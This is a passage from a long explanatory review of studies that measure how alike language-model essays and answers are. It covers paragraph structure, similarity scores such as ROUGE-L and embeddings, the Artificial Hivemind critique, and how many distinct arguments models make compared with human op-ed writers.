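Other differences depended on the format. In the *Times* debates, the models also turned to proposals after rebuttals and concessions about twice as often as people did, but in *Boston Review* those gaps were small. The models were more likely than people to follow one rebuttal with another in *Boston Review*, and less likely in the *Times*. The sequence thesis, support, proposal made up 5.8% of all runs of three paragraphs in the models' *Times* essays and 1.6% in the human ones. It was almost absent from both in *Boston Review*. Even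 in the *Times* debates, only a minority of essays contain it. If every essay had six paragraphs, and so four runs of three, the sequence would appear in about 23% of the models' essays and 6% of the human ones.

The "diversified" prompt asked for variety, including in the flow of the argument, but changed little. In the *Times* debates, the models' essays opened with a thesis slightly less often and used slightly more exposition and narration. Argumentation still accounted for 89.7% of their paragraphs, compared with 71.5% of the human ones. When the models received a human writer's position, biography and tone, the share was 89.1%.

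The role labels are rough. Two of the researchers independently labelled 83 paragraphs and chose exactly the same roles for only 54.2% of them. After they settled their disagreements, Gemini matched their agreed labels 51.3% of the time. This test is strict, because a paragraph with two roles counts as a match only if both roles are the same. Gemini did much better on mode, at 91.5%. Random errors would mostly make differences between models and people harder to detect, but a consistent error, such as labelling any brisk final paragraph as a proposal, could create a false difference.

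Paragraph breaks also affect the transition rates. If an essay has four supporting paragraphs and then a proposal, one in four of its transitions from support leads to the proposal. If an editor merges the four paragraphs into two, the rate becomes one in two, although the argument hasn't changed. Some of the gap could therefore come from people writing shorter paragraphs.

A more basic problem is that these figures are averages, which can differ between models and people without any convergence. In the *Times* debates, a model's supporting paragraph was followed by more support 36% of the time, by a proposal 29% of the time and by something else 35% of the time. For people, the split was 51%, 12% and 37%, so on those three outcomes, what a person writes next is easier to guess. Showing that models organise essays more uniformly would require comparing essays with one another.

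### Comparing one text with another

*Saying More Than They Know* (2026) measured how evenly writers distributed rhetorical devices through argumentative essays. Models distributed them more evenly than either of two groups of human writers. The models' scores also varied less from text to text, with a standard deviation of 0.083, compared with 0.143 for one of the human groups. This is evidence that the models' essays are alike in how they distribute rhetorical devices, but not that they order their arguments alike.

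*QUDsim* (Namuduri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared documents in pairs. It treats each passage as the answer to an unstated question, such as why someone kept a secret. GPT-4o split each document into segments, removed the names and details, and wrote one or two questions that each segment answers. Two segments match if each answers the other's questions.

In one case, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote two stories in which the head of NASA tells the incoming president a secret, which was that the Earth is flat in one story and that it is the centre of the solar system in the other. Both stories went through a briefing, the reasons for the deception and the burden of preventing upheaval. A person given the flat-Earth prompt wrote a recollection of memories instead, so the prompt didn't require that structure. More generally, texts by different models on different prompts were more alike in structure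 than human-written obituaries of different people. But only 10 of the 100 documents were by people, they were nearly three times as long as the generated ones, and none was an opinion essay.

### Student essays revised by a model

*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* compares essays written by students, essays written by a model, and student essays revised by a model. It uses 1,375 student essays on car-free cities and the US electoral college. GPT-5-mini wrote the same number of essays from scratch and revised each student essay separately under three prompts. The first prompt was simply to improve the essay. The second was to strengthen the argument's structure, add counterarguments and rebuttals, and improve the logic between paragraphs. The third was to rewrite the essay in the model's own way.

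GPT-5 then scored all 6,875 essays on six dimensions, including overall quality. The table shows how the variance (spread) of scores on the other five dimensions changed from the students' originals. A minus sign means the essays became more alike.

| Dimension | "Improve" | Structural instructions | "Rewrite" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion (logical links within and between paragraphs) | −78% | −68% | −69% |
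| Originality (departure from standard outlines) | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth (layers of reasoning between claim and evidence) | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Number and integration of viewpoints | +30% | +4% | +46% |
| Movement between abstract and concrete | +36% | +41% | +31% |

Cohesion shows the clearest convergence. The students with the weakest cohesion averaged 2.09 out of 5 and those with the strongest averaged 3.49. After the request to improve, the two groups averaged 4.07 and 4.12.

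Depth is the only dimension on which the prompt reversed the result, and it did so on both topics. The paper concludes that homogenisation depends on how people use a model and isn't built into it. It argues that a vague request gives every essay the same light polish, while specific instructions make the model respond to what each student wrote. The depth scores give a reason to doubt this explanation. They averaged 3.36 with a standard deviation of 0.37 under the structural instructions, and 3.37 with a standard deviation of 0.35 when GPT-5-mini wrote alone, with no student essay to respond to. The extra spread may therefore be the model's own, and it looks large because the students' scores had a standard deviation of only 0.27.

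Two essays can both earn a 4 for cohesion and have completely different structures, so similar scores don't imply similar outlines either. GPT-5 rated the students' original essays as more formulaic on average than the ones GPT-5-mini wrote alone, with mean originality scores of 1.51 and 2.01, even though the scores of GPT-5-mini's essays were far more uniform. The revisions were also simulated, and students might have preserved more of the original structure if they had chosen which changes to keep.

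### Testing a template on new texts

Researchers who find a common outline in one collection need to check it on other texts, as they do with overused phrases. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) does this with replies to people seeking emotional support. Those replies are a different genre from opinion essays, so only the method applies here.

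The researchers defined ten tactics, such as paraphrasing the person's situation, validating their feelings and giving advice. They assigned each tactic a letter and represented each reply as a string of letters. They then wrote templates as regular expressions, which describe patterns in strings and can include optional and repeated parts. Their basic template begins with an optional expression of emotion, followed by paraphrasing and validation in any order, optional encouragement, and then advice, information and more paraphrasing.

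Each template was judged by the share of replies it matched and by how much of a matching reply it covered. Both measures are necessary because a very short template matches nearly every reply but describes little of it. On the replies used in the search for templates, the longest template matched 83% to 90% of each model's replies and covered 85% to 92% of a matching reply. On new replies from newer versions of the models, it matched 60% to 83%. The drop shows why it is worth testing templates on new replies, though a change from human annotators to an automatic one may also have contributed.

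The human results varied much more. The template matched 40.3% of replies by hired writers with psychology training, but only 6.4% of popular Reddit comments. A human baseline can therefore depend heavily on who the writers are and what they were asked to do. Even where the figures are low, people may have a template of their own, because the researchers were looking for the models' usual pattern. A fair test would find the template that best fits the human replies and check how often it matches new ones.

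### Genre, instructions or habit

Some of the order in generated essays surely comes from convention. *Saying More Than They Know* found that 76.0% of the models' texts ended by resolving the question, compared with 66.7% and 69.3% in the two human groups, a difference that was not statistically significant. Ending with a resolution seems to be a convention of argumentative essays, whether a person or a model writes them. Convention can't easily explain the gaps that Kim and colleagues found, because their human writers answered the same questions in the same kind of publication.

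The models' shared instructions might explain some of the gaps, though. Telling writers to engage directly with the issue could encourage them to open with the thesis, and asking for evidence and reasoning favours argumentation over storytelling. The "diversified" prompt asked for variety but kept both instructions, so it still pushed every essay in the same direction.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving people and models the same briefs on the same wide range of questions. One brief would be a plain request for an opinion essay. Another would repeat the instructions from the original prompt, and a third would be a request for an essay that opens with a story and holds back its claim until the end. Researchers would then count how often two essays on different questions have the same sequence of roles. If genre explains the pattern, people's essays should match one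 another about as often as the models' do, even under the plain brief. If the instructions explain it, adding them should increase matches for both people and models. If the pattern is a habit of the models, their essays should still match more often than people's under the same brief. The third brief would test whether directly requesting a different structure breaks that habit.

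## Similarity scores for whole essays and what they miss

Phrase counts and paragraph labels each capture one aspect of an essay. To get a single number for how alike a set of essays is, researchers usually compute a similarity score for each pair and average the scores.

### An early score for essays on one topic

For the experiment mentioned earlier, reported in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 freelance writers to answer ten questions from a *New York Times* series for students, such as what the most important things are that students learn at school. In each session, a writer produced three essays of about 300 words on different topics, one alone, one with suggestions from GPT-3, a pretrained model, and one with suggestions from InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. With either model, the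 writer could press a key to see five possible continuations and accept, edit or ignore them. The experiment produced 100 essays in each condition, ten per topic.

Padmakumar and He defined an essay's homogenization score as its average similarity to the other essays on the same topic. For an essay d on topic t,

hom(d) = (sum of sim(d, d′) over every other essay d′ on topic t) ÷ (number of other essays on topic t)

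If a topic has only three essays, and essay A has a similarity of 0.10 to essay B and 0.20 to essay C, then A's score is the average, 0.15. The score for a whole condition is the average of its essays' scores.

The formula works with any measure of similarity. Padmakumar and He mainly used ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps, and converts its length into a score from 0 to 1. To compare ideas more than phrasing, they first had GPT-3.5 summarise each essay as a list of about seven key points.

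The similarity scores were 0.1536 for essays people wrote alone, 0.1578 with GPT-3 and 0.1660 with InstructGPT. Only the InstructGPT essays were significantly more alike than the others. Their score was about 8% higher than that of essays written alone, and the increase also appeared when comparing the full essays and when using a different similarity measure. The statistical test treats the scores as independent, but they aren't quite, because each pair's similarity counts towards both essays' scores and the same people wrote several essays. The evidence is therefore probably a little weaker than the test result suggests.

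The software recorded every keystroke, so the researchers could trace each key point to the person or the model. The writers' own key points were about equally alike whichever model they used, but InstructGPT's key points were more alike than GPT-3's. The five continuations InstructGPT offered at a time were also more alike than GPT-3's, with an average ROUGE-L of 0.20 against 0.11. The extra similarity seems to have come from the model's text rather than from writers changing their style to match it. InstructGPT wrote only about a third of each essay, so essays it wrote entirely might have been even more alike.

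The formula never compares essays on different topics, so it can only detect convergence among essays answering the same question. The repeated phrases in this experiment suggest that the distinction between convergence within and across topics matters, though the counts are too small to prove much. In essays written with InstructGPT, the most common five-word phrases mostly echoed the question, such as "selfish to pursue risky sports", which appeared 11 times. People writing alone repeated phrases less, but the ones they repeated were more often phrases that would fit any topic, like "but on the other hand".

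### Embeddings and the Artificial Hivemind

ROUGE-L depends on shared words. It would find almost nothing in common between "the levy hurts the poor" and "low earners bear the burden of this tax", although they make the same point. Embedding similarity is meant to solve this problem. A model trained for the purpose converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

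cosine(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … ) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

If two numbers represent each text, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) each have length 5, and their cosine is (12 + 12) ÷ 25, or 0.96. Vectors at right angles have a cosine of 0, and identical ones have a cosine of 1.

The best-known study of convergence to use this measure is *Artificial Hivemind*. It won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2026). The researchers collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot. They tested more than 70 models on 100 of these requests and reported results for 25 in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times, at settings that allow a lot of randomness.

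The average similarity between pairs of a model's 50 answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and request. Pairs drawn at random from the whole collection, which nearly always answered different requests, scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers to the same request from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the models.

Two Qwen models, when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, both produced "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." They come from the same company, so they may well share training data. But DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both used the phrase "with bold, eye-catching" to advertise the same iPhone cases.

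Few of the requests were for anything like an opinion essay. Over half of the 26,000 were for creative content, and the researchers kept only requests of 200 characters or fewer. The study's main result is about convergence among answers to the same request, and the random pairs were only a baseline.

### How similar should two different answers be?

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this point of comparison is too weak. One of their random pairs is a blurb for a religion called the Next Exodus Society and an account of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Almost any two answers to the same question, whether written by people or models, will be more alike than those two texts.

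A harder test compares answers that express different ideas in response to the same prompt. One metaphor might describe time as a river and another as a thief. In opinion writing, one essay might oppose a sugar tax because it costs the poor most, and another because shoppers would drive to the next town. If pairs like these score close to 0.8, a score of 0.8 can't show that two answers share an idea.

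The original researchers gave Schaeffer and colleagues the answers from 43 of their models, and the critics used two methods to find pairs of answers with different ideas. For 15 prompts, the model Claude Fable 5 assigned each of 100 answers per prompt to one core idea. For 50 prompts, a clustering algorithm grouped the answers by their embeddings, and the critics paired answers from different groups. The second method is partly circular because it uses the same embeddings to form the groups and to measure similarity, but the two methods gave similar results.

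| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | about 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas according to a model reading the text | 0.703 | 20% |
| Same prompt, different groups according to the embeddings | 0.723 | 32% |
| Same prompt, whatever the ideas, as *Artificial Hivemind* reported | not given | 61.2% |

Most of the gap between 0.11 and 0.8 therefore comes from answering the same prompt, but the last row shows that the shared prompt doesn't explain all of the similarity. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 about twice as often as different-idea pairs by one method (61.2 ÷ 32) and about three times as often by the other (61.2 ÷ 20).

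To estimate how much repetition that would take, suppose that 20% of different-idea pairs and all same-idea pairs score above 0.8. About 52% of all pairs must then share an idea for 61.2% of all pairs to score above 0.8. If 32% of different-idea pairs score that high, the required share falls to 43%. In practice, some same-idea pairs would score lower, so the required share would be larger. On these numbers, many of the answers repeated each other's ideas.

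But the two sets of pairs differ too much for the exact ratio to be reliable. The 61.2% is for answers from the same model, under a sampling method called min-p that should increase variety. The different-idea pairs came from the combined output of 43 models, so most of them probably pair answers by different models. If two answers by one model are more similar because they share a style, part of the gap comes from style rather than ideas.

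The meaning of the 61.2% is also unclear. *Artificial Hivemind* describes it as a share of pairs, but the accompanying chart seems to show the share of prompts whose average similarity exceeds 0.8. If so, it should be compared with the share of prompts whose different-idea pairs typically exceed 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues give this as 11 of 50 by clustering and 1 of 15 by reading the text, which would make the remaining effect larger than they estimate.

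Even with a better reference level, cosine similarity is a rough guide to whether two answers share an idea. A randomly chosen same-idea pair scores higher than a randomly chosen different-idea pair about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

These numbers don't carry over directly to opinion essays. Two 350-word essays on one question have more room to mention the same facts than two one-line metaphors, so essays with different arguments might easily score above 0.7. To interpret a score of 0.8, a researcher would first have to measure the typical score for essays that answer the same question with different arguments.

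### One river, hardly any weavers

Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the study's most famous example. *Artificial Hivemind* reported that 50 metaphors about time from each of 25 models formed "just two primary clusters", one of time as a river and the other of time as a weaver. The evidence was a scatter plot that reduced each embedding to two numbers. For the 43 models' answers, such a plot keeps less than a fifth of the variation in the embeddings, so very different answers can appear side by side.

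Claude Fable 5 labelled what each of the 2,150 answers from those 43 models compared time to. Of these answers, 90.2% mentioned a river. The next most common comparison was a thief, at 4.5%. Weaving appeared in 3.3%, about as often as many other comparisons. Of 750 new answers from 15 mostly newer models, 80.5% mentioned a river and 13.6% a weaver.

Schaeffer and colleagues also report the effective number of metaphors in the new answers, which is the number of equally common metaphors that would produce the same diversity. It was 6.2, but some models had listed several metaphors to choose from. Among the answers that offered only one, it was 1.9, slightly less than two equal clusters would give. So the description was wrong, but these answers were at least as concentrated as it implied.

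The results also varied greatly by topic. For each of twelve topics, the critics measured the share of answers that used the most common idea. It was about 72% for metaphors about change and 68% for time, but only 23% for nature. Someone who tested only nature would have reported far more variety. Studies of essays face the same risk if they use only a handful of questions, since some questions have one obvious answer and others don't.

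No one knows either how often people would have chosen the river, which writers have used as an image of time since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out by paying people online to answer three prompts. They suspected that models had written most of the submissions, so they didn't use them.

### Embeddings hardly notice the writer once the topic changes

In an appendix to the critique, Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to different prompts. The median similarity was 0.111 for pairs of answers from the same model and 0.109 for pairs from two different models. These results matter more for cross-topic convergence than the rest of the dispute.

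If embeddings captured a model's habits, two answers by the same model should be noticeably closer than two answers by different models, even on unrelated subjects. In samples of 500 pairs, the difference is 0.002, which is effectively zero.

The most likely explanation is that the embeddings barely register the habits models carry from one subject to another. The evidence on wording and structure makes it hard to believe that models have no such habits. Developers train general-purpose embedding models largely for search, where a good result is a text on the right subject. A query about leaf blowers shouldn't bring up an essay on library fines just because both open with the same phrase. A low similarity between essays on different questions therefore doesn't show that they differ in phrasing, outline or kind of argument.

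The comparison can only detect habits that distinguish one model from another. A style shared by all 43 models would raise both numbers equally, so it would not create a gap between them. A total of 0.11 leaves little room for such an effect, but only human answers to the same prompts could show whether a shared machine style accounts for part of it.

The prompts also varied widely. Opinion essays on different questions share a genre, so they would probably score above 0.11, and the writer's habits might show up a little more. Testing this would require only essays by several models on many questions, and the same comparison between pairs of essays by the same model and pairs by different models.

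### Twenty-five measures instead of one

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single score with 25 measures. Four concern content: embedding similarity, BLEU, ROUGE-L and a sentence-matching score. The others cover vocabulary, grammar, layout and style, including MTLD, the mix of parts of speech, the use of headers and lists, and emotional tone. Two of these record whether an answer begins with a stock phrase such as "That's a great question" and whether it ends with one such as "I hope this helps".

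To compute the sentence-matching score for two answers, a program embeds every sentence and finds its best match in the other answer. It averages these similarities in each direction, then combines the two averages. Two answers score high only if each contains something close to every point in the other.

To find out which measures match readers' judgments, the researchers asked eight people to rate the similarity of 90 pairs of answers from 1 to 5, with three ratings per pair. The raters first judged overall similarity and, a day later, judged the same pairs separately on meaning and on form (layout, sentence construction and tone). Meaning influenced the overall ratings more than form did, but form still mattered when the researchers held meaning constant.

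Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.42 with the ratings of meaning and 0.14 (not statistically significant) with the ratings of form. Sentence matching with the same embedding model did better on meaning, at 0.61. Even BLEU and ROUGE-L, which only measure word overlap, reached 0.54 and 0.53 on meaning. Form ratings were most closely related to whether the answers used lists (0.59).

A high similarity score can mislead. When two models were asked about linear graphs, which are points joined in a line, one gave a long answer with headings, a correct definition and a list of applications. The other gave a short answer whose definition describes a closed loop and contradicts its own example. The pair's embedding similarity was 0.85, but raters gave it 2 out of 5 overall, with 3 for meaning and 1 for form. Two essays that use the same facts to reach opposite conclusions could presumably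 also get a high score.

There are reasons not to rely too heavily on these correlations. The raters often disagreed about meaning. Their agreement score was 0.33 for meaning and 0.61 for form, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With only 90 pairs, some of the difference between the correlations of 0.42 and 0.61 may be due to chance. The researchers also left out pairs with extremely high or low embedding similarity, which tends to weaken its correlation with anything else, and they edited some answers to vary the form while keeping the meaning. Lists and headers matter a lot in chatbot answers but rarely appear in newspaper opinion pieces, so readers of essays would have to judge form by other features.

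### A common scale for different measures

The 25 measures have different units, so Qiu and colleagues needed a way to compare them. They collected answers from 18 models to 279 open-ended prompts, after removing any instructions about style or format. Each model gave at least 30 usable answers to each prompt. About a sixth of the original 300 prompts asked for an opinion, for example on whether athletes' pay should depend on how popular their sport is. Most of the models were small, and the researchers note that larger ones may behave differently.

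For each measure, they computed three average distances, where a larger distance means that two answers are less alike. The first is between answers to the same prompt by the same model, the second is between answers to the same prompt by different models, and the third is between answers drawn at random from all prompts and models. They combined the three as follows:

N = (random distance − between-model distance) ÷ (random distance − within-model distance)

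N is 1 if essays by two different models differ no more than essays by the same model, and 0 if two models' essays on the same prompt differ as much as random pairs do.

| Measure | Within-model distance | Between-model distance | Random distance | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence matching | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Mix of parts of speech | 0.016 | 0.034 | 0.077 | 0.715 |
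| ROUGE-L | 0.736 | 0.822 | 0.910 | 0.505 |
| Vocabulary variety (MTLD) | 21.57 | 38.18 | 46.46 | 0.332 |
| Use of headers | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| Opening formula | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |
| Closing formula | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

For embeddings, the top of the fraction is 0.895 − 0.176 = 0.719 and the bottom is 0.895 − 0.101 = 0.794, which gives about 0.91. For opening formulas, the fraction is 0.033 ÷ 0.289, or about 0.11. (The table shows the paper's own values of N, 0.905 and 0.115, which differ slightly because the printed distances are rounded.)

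Qiu and colleagues conclude that models "say similar things in different words". Switching models barely changes an answer's embedding, relative to how much the embeddings of random answers differ, but it changes the opening formula almost as much as switching both the model and the prompt does. A newspaper that used several chatbots would get more variety in how its articles open and close than in what they say.

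However, the 0.905 depends on the same kind of random pair that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised. The between-model distance is 74% larger than the within-model distance, and it looks small only because answers to unrelated prompts are so far apart. If the reference were answers to the same prompt with different ideas, and their distance were 0.30, N would be (0.30 − 0.176) ÷ (0.30 − 0.101), or 0.62. The 0.30 is based on the critique's median similarity of about 0.70, which comes from a different embedding model, so this calculation only illustrates how much the choice of reference matters.

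### Why the random pairs need a human counterpart

Random pairs are the only part of this study that compares answers to different prompts. But N can be close to zero even when every model repeats itself on every topic, so it is not a reliable measure of cross-topic convergence.

If nine of the 18 models always begin with "Great question!" and the other nine never do, the within-model distance is 0 because no model varies. Of the 153 possible pairs of models, 81 join a model that uses the phrase with one that doesn't, so the between-model distance is 81 ÷ 153, or 0.53. The random distance is slightly lower, at 0.50, because some random pairs come from the same model. N is then (0.50 − 0.53) ÷ 0.50, or about −0.06. A reader could take a value that low as a sign of variety, even though each model follows the same rule on every subject.

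If all 18 models always began with "Great question!", every distance would be 0 and N would be 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. The formula therefore couldn't score the most extreme cross-topic convergence possible. Qiu and colleagues partly acknowledge this problem. They warn that random pairs are not a strict upper limit for measures that hardly depend on the prompt, and they advise reading N as a relative ranking alongside the raw distances.

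The raw distances are more useful for studying essays on different questions. Going from two models on the same prompt to a random pair of essays mainly changes the prompt, since about 94% of random pairs should still involve two models. The embedding distance rises fivefold, from 0.176 to 0.895, which confirms that it mostly tracks the subject. The distance for opening formulas rises only from 0.324 to 0.357, and for closing formulas from 0.304 to 0.327. Measures that barely change with the prompt are most likely to reveal habits that persist across topics.

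A random distance still can't show convergence by itself. For parts of speech it is 0.077, and the study doesn't show whether that is small. If answers by different people to different prompts were 0.120 apart, the models' answers would be unusually uniform in grammar. If people's answers were also 0.077 apart, the models' score would only reflect the regularity of written English. If people's answers were 0.050 apart, the models' answers would be more varied than people's.

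People would need to answer the same prompts at about the same length. Researchers would also have to split the random pairs, comparing two essays by the same model with two by the same person, and essays by two different models with essays by two different people. The *New York Times* essays that Kim and colleagues collected would suit the second comparison well.

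## How many different arguments essays make on one question

Two essays can get a high similarity score and still argue for opposite things, so checking whether they make the same argument means reading them. Kim and colleagues had a model, Gemini 3 Flash, reduce every essay in their newspaper and magazine debates to a short list of claims, then compare claims from different essays two at a time.

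### Extracting and matching arguments

For each essay, Gemini wrote one sentence stating the main argument and one for each supporting argument, usually four or five. One of the researchers checked the results for 30 human essays. All 30 main arguments were accurate, all 134 supporting arguments appeared in the essays, and Gemini had missed no substantive reasons.

Gemini then read pairs of main arguments from the same debate and gave each pair one of four labels.

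| Label | Meaning | Example from the debates |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | The same position in different words | Both essays on internet-connected devices call for built-in security and openness about data |
| Strong overlap | The same core claim, with additions | Both essays on overfishing want people to eat less vulnerable species, and one adds regulation |
| Weak overlap | The same leaning, but a different central claim | Both essays doubt that veganism suits everyone, one because it takes knowledge and supplements, the other because bodies differ |
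| Different | No shared position | One essay calls trading in emission permits ineffective and unfair, and the other calls it the only feasible way to cut emissions |

Two arguments match if they are equivalent or overlap strongly. Supporting arguments get the same labels as main arguments, but they can match even if the essays disagree, while opposing main arguments never match.

Two of the researchers also labelled 100 pairs of main arguments by hand. They chose the same label for 72% of the pairs and agreed on whether the arguments matched for 90%. Gemini agreed with each of them about matches 93% of the time, at least as often as they agreed with each other. The researchers didn't check pairs of supporting arguments this way.

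### The unique rate

An argument is unique if it matches no other argument in its group. Larger groups offer more chances of a match, so Kim and colleagues ask what would happen in samples of a fixed size. The unique rate is the share of arguments in a random sample of m arguments that would, on average, have no match in the sample:

U(m) = average over all arguments i of [ C(n − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) ÷ C(n − 1, m − 1) ]

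Here n is the number of arguments in the group, dᵢ is the number of other arguments in the group that match argument i, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The denominator is the number of samples that include argument i, and the numerator is the number of those that include none of its matches.

Suppose that five essays discuss library fines, and three of them argue that fines keep children from borrowing.

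| Main argument | Matches | Chance of no match in a sample of 3 | Chance of no match in a sample of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines keep children from borrowing (three essays) | 2 each | 1/6 each | 0 each |
| Fines pay for new books (one essay) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Nobody could enforce fines (one essay) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unique rate | | 0.5 | 0.4 |

In a sample of three, C(2, 2) is 1 and C(4, 2) is 6 for the first argument, so its value is 1/6. The average over the five essays is (3 × 1/6 + 2 × 1) ÷ 5, or 0.5. A sample of five includes every essay, so only the last two arguments are unique, and the rate is 2 ÷ 5, or 0.4.

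The unique rate doesn't show how many different arguments a group of essays makes. In a sample of six essays, the rate is 0 if all six make the same argument, but it is also 0 if they make three arguments, two essays each. The effective number of arguments is 1 in the first case and 3 in the second. So a rate near zero for five models doesn't mean that all five usually agree, because the rate is also 0 when three make one argument and two make another.

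### The models' usual answers

For main arguments, Kim and colleagues used samples of five, or fewer if a debate had fewer human writers. In the *Times* debates, 65.3% of human main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the arguments from models that received only the question. In *Boston Review*, the rates were 78.6% and 18.4%, and the human rate was higher in 58 of the 61 forums. In the *Times* debates, 77% of the models' arguments matched an argument made by at least one human writer.

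But the 3.4% describes only the models' most typical answers, because one central essay represented each model. Leaving out the less typical answers could lower the unique rate a lot. Suppose that each of five models makes the same argument in 60% of its runs and an argument found in no other essay in the other 40%. All five central essays would make the common argument, so the unique rate would be 0. If one essay were drawn at random from each model instead, the unique rate would average about 42%. It would average only about 10% if the models made the common argument in 90% of their runs.

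The example probably overstates the variety of the models' arguments, since their less usual answers are likely to overlap too, and even 42% is well below the human rate. Kim and colleagues don't report how often each model departed from its usual argument, so the rate when each model answers once could be anywhere from about 3% to several times that. Repeatedly drawing one essay per model at random would measure this rate.

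Memorisation could also explain the models' agreement, since they may have been trained on these debates and memorised the same essays. Kim and colleagues tested this on the six most recent *Boston Review* forums, published between May 2025 and February 2026. The unique rate was 84.0% for humans and 35.6% for models, so the models still repeated one another far more than people did.

This is a weak test for most of the models. All six forums appeared after the end of Gemini 3.1 Pro's training data, but only one is clearly new to GPT-5.5 and only one to Claude Opus 4.7. The developers of DeepSeek and Minimax don't disclose their cutoff dates. The models' rate on these six forums was almost twice their rate on all the forums, as one would expect if memorisation caused part of the convergence. But six forums provide only 30 representative arguments, so the increase could easily be due to chance.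 Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out memorisation in the older debates.

### Asking for variety

The "diversified" prompt asked each model for as many essays as the debate had human writers, with as much variety as possible. Every essay counted, so the results don't depend on the choice of representatives. Within its own set of essays for the *Times* debates, Gemini had a unique rate of 82.4%, DeepSeek 62.6%, Claude 58.5%, Minimax 53.2% and GPT 45.0%. The comparable human rate was 61.9%, which is lower than 65.3% because it includes all the writers in a debate instead of samples of at most five. When asked for variety, Gemini varied its main arguments more than the human writers did, and DeepSeek and Claude came close to the human rate.

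A set of essays can make varied arguments and still miss some that people made. Kim and colleagues grouped matching human arguments and measured the share of groups that each model covered in at least one essay. This ranged from 50% for Claude to 55% for Gemini. All five models together covered 73.9%, with five times as many essays as the human writers. In *Boston Review*, the five together covered 63.1%.

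Together, the models produced 98.1% of the arguments that several people made, but 67.8% of those that only one person made. On the question about cleanliness, four of the five models produced the argument for better hand washing, and four produced the argument that blames social pressures and advertising. The arguments about cultural differences, suburban order and religious purification each came from only one model. On overcrowded national parks, one human writer proposed raising entrance fees, but none of the models' essays did.

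The models also made arguments that no writer in the debate had made. In the *Times* debates, only 47.6% to 60.3% of a model's diversified arguments matched a human one, and in *Boston Review* the figure for all five models together was 27.6%. For example, three models produced the argument that restaurants should take salt shakers off their tables to reduce sodium consumption, which none of the six human writers suggested. Other people have almost certainly made that argument, and many reasonable arguments will be missing from a debate with only six writers.

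All five models also shared some of the additional arguments. In the debate about Silicon Valley's influence in Washington, they all argued that bringing technology workers into government is necessary to fix failing services. In the debate about veganism, they all argued that it can't be good for everyone until society makes plant-based food accessible. No human writer made either argument. Gemini's 82.4% measures only how much Gemini's essays differ from one another, so an editor who asked all five models for variety could still receive the same additional argument from each. These are selected examples, and Kim and colleagues don't report how often this happened across the debates.

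### Would other people recover more than half?

Whether recovering half of the human arguments is a poor result depends on how many another group of people would recover. Kim and colleagues don't report that number, but their unique rate gives a rough estimate. They found that 61.9% of human arguments had no match among the other writers in the debate, so the other writers matched only 38.1%, while a single model asked for variety recovered at least half.

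The comparison is rough. The other writers had one essay fewer than the model, which explains some of the difference. But the model's figure counts each group of matching arguments once, and counting each writer separately would probably raise it, because models find popular arguments more easily. The additions also look less strange when compared with how often human writers match each other. In the *Times* debates, about half or more of a model's diversified arguments matched a human one, while a human writer's argument matched another human writer's 38.1% of the time.

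In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) split human responses into two equal samples. They measured how much of the first sample was matched by the second, and how much was matched by the same number of model responses. A response counted as matched if its embedding was close enough to that of at least one response in the other set. For Harry Potter fan fiction, the second human sample matched 88.5% of the first, while five open models averaged 46.7%. The gaps were even larger in tests of unusual uses for objects and of word association.

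Those models were small, and none of the tasks involved opinion essays. The human figure is also much higher than 38.1% partly because the samples were much larger, with 2,000 human passages in one fan fiction comparison, and partly because having close embeddings is a different standard from sharing an argument. Still, the second human sample also had more trouble covering less typical responses, though the models fell even further behind. Some of the gap between 98.1% and 67.8% in the debates may therefore exist because one-off arguments are hard for any newcomer to guess.

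Recovery also depends on how broad the categories are. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared the topics covered in generated and human book reviews. When Gemini 2.5 wrote as different personas, its reviews covered 98.0% of the topics people raised. Two reviewers can discuss the same topic and disagree completely, so covering nearly every topic is much easier than covering nearly every argument.

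### Editors chose the human writers

Editors may have chosen the human writers because they disagreed. Sewell Chan, then deputy editor of the *Times* opinion pages, said that the newspaper approached experts "to find fresh viewpoints" and wanted the opposite of television's like-minded pundits, according to the Daily Northwestern's *Panelists discuss op-ed pieces, links between history, journalism* (2012). But Chan was talking about opinion pieces generally, and contrast wasn't always the only aim in Room for Debate. In one panel listed by The New York Times (2017), former presidential speechwriters offered suggestions for an inaugural address.

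If editors avoided duplicates, the 65.3% is too high for people in general and the 38.1% is too low. Two writers on one panel may differ because an editor wanted them to, but a second editor filling the same roles might invite people who repeat much of what the first panel said. A second, independently invited panel for each question would show how much of the first panel's range of arguments other people produce. Kim and colleagues list several limitations of their study but don't discuss this selection.

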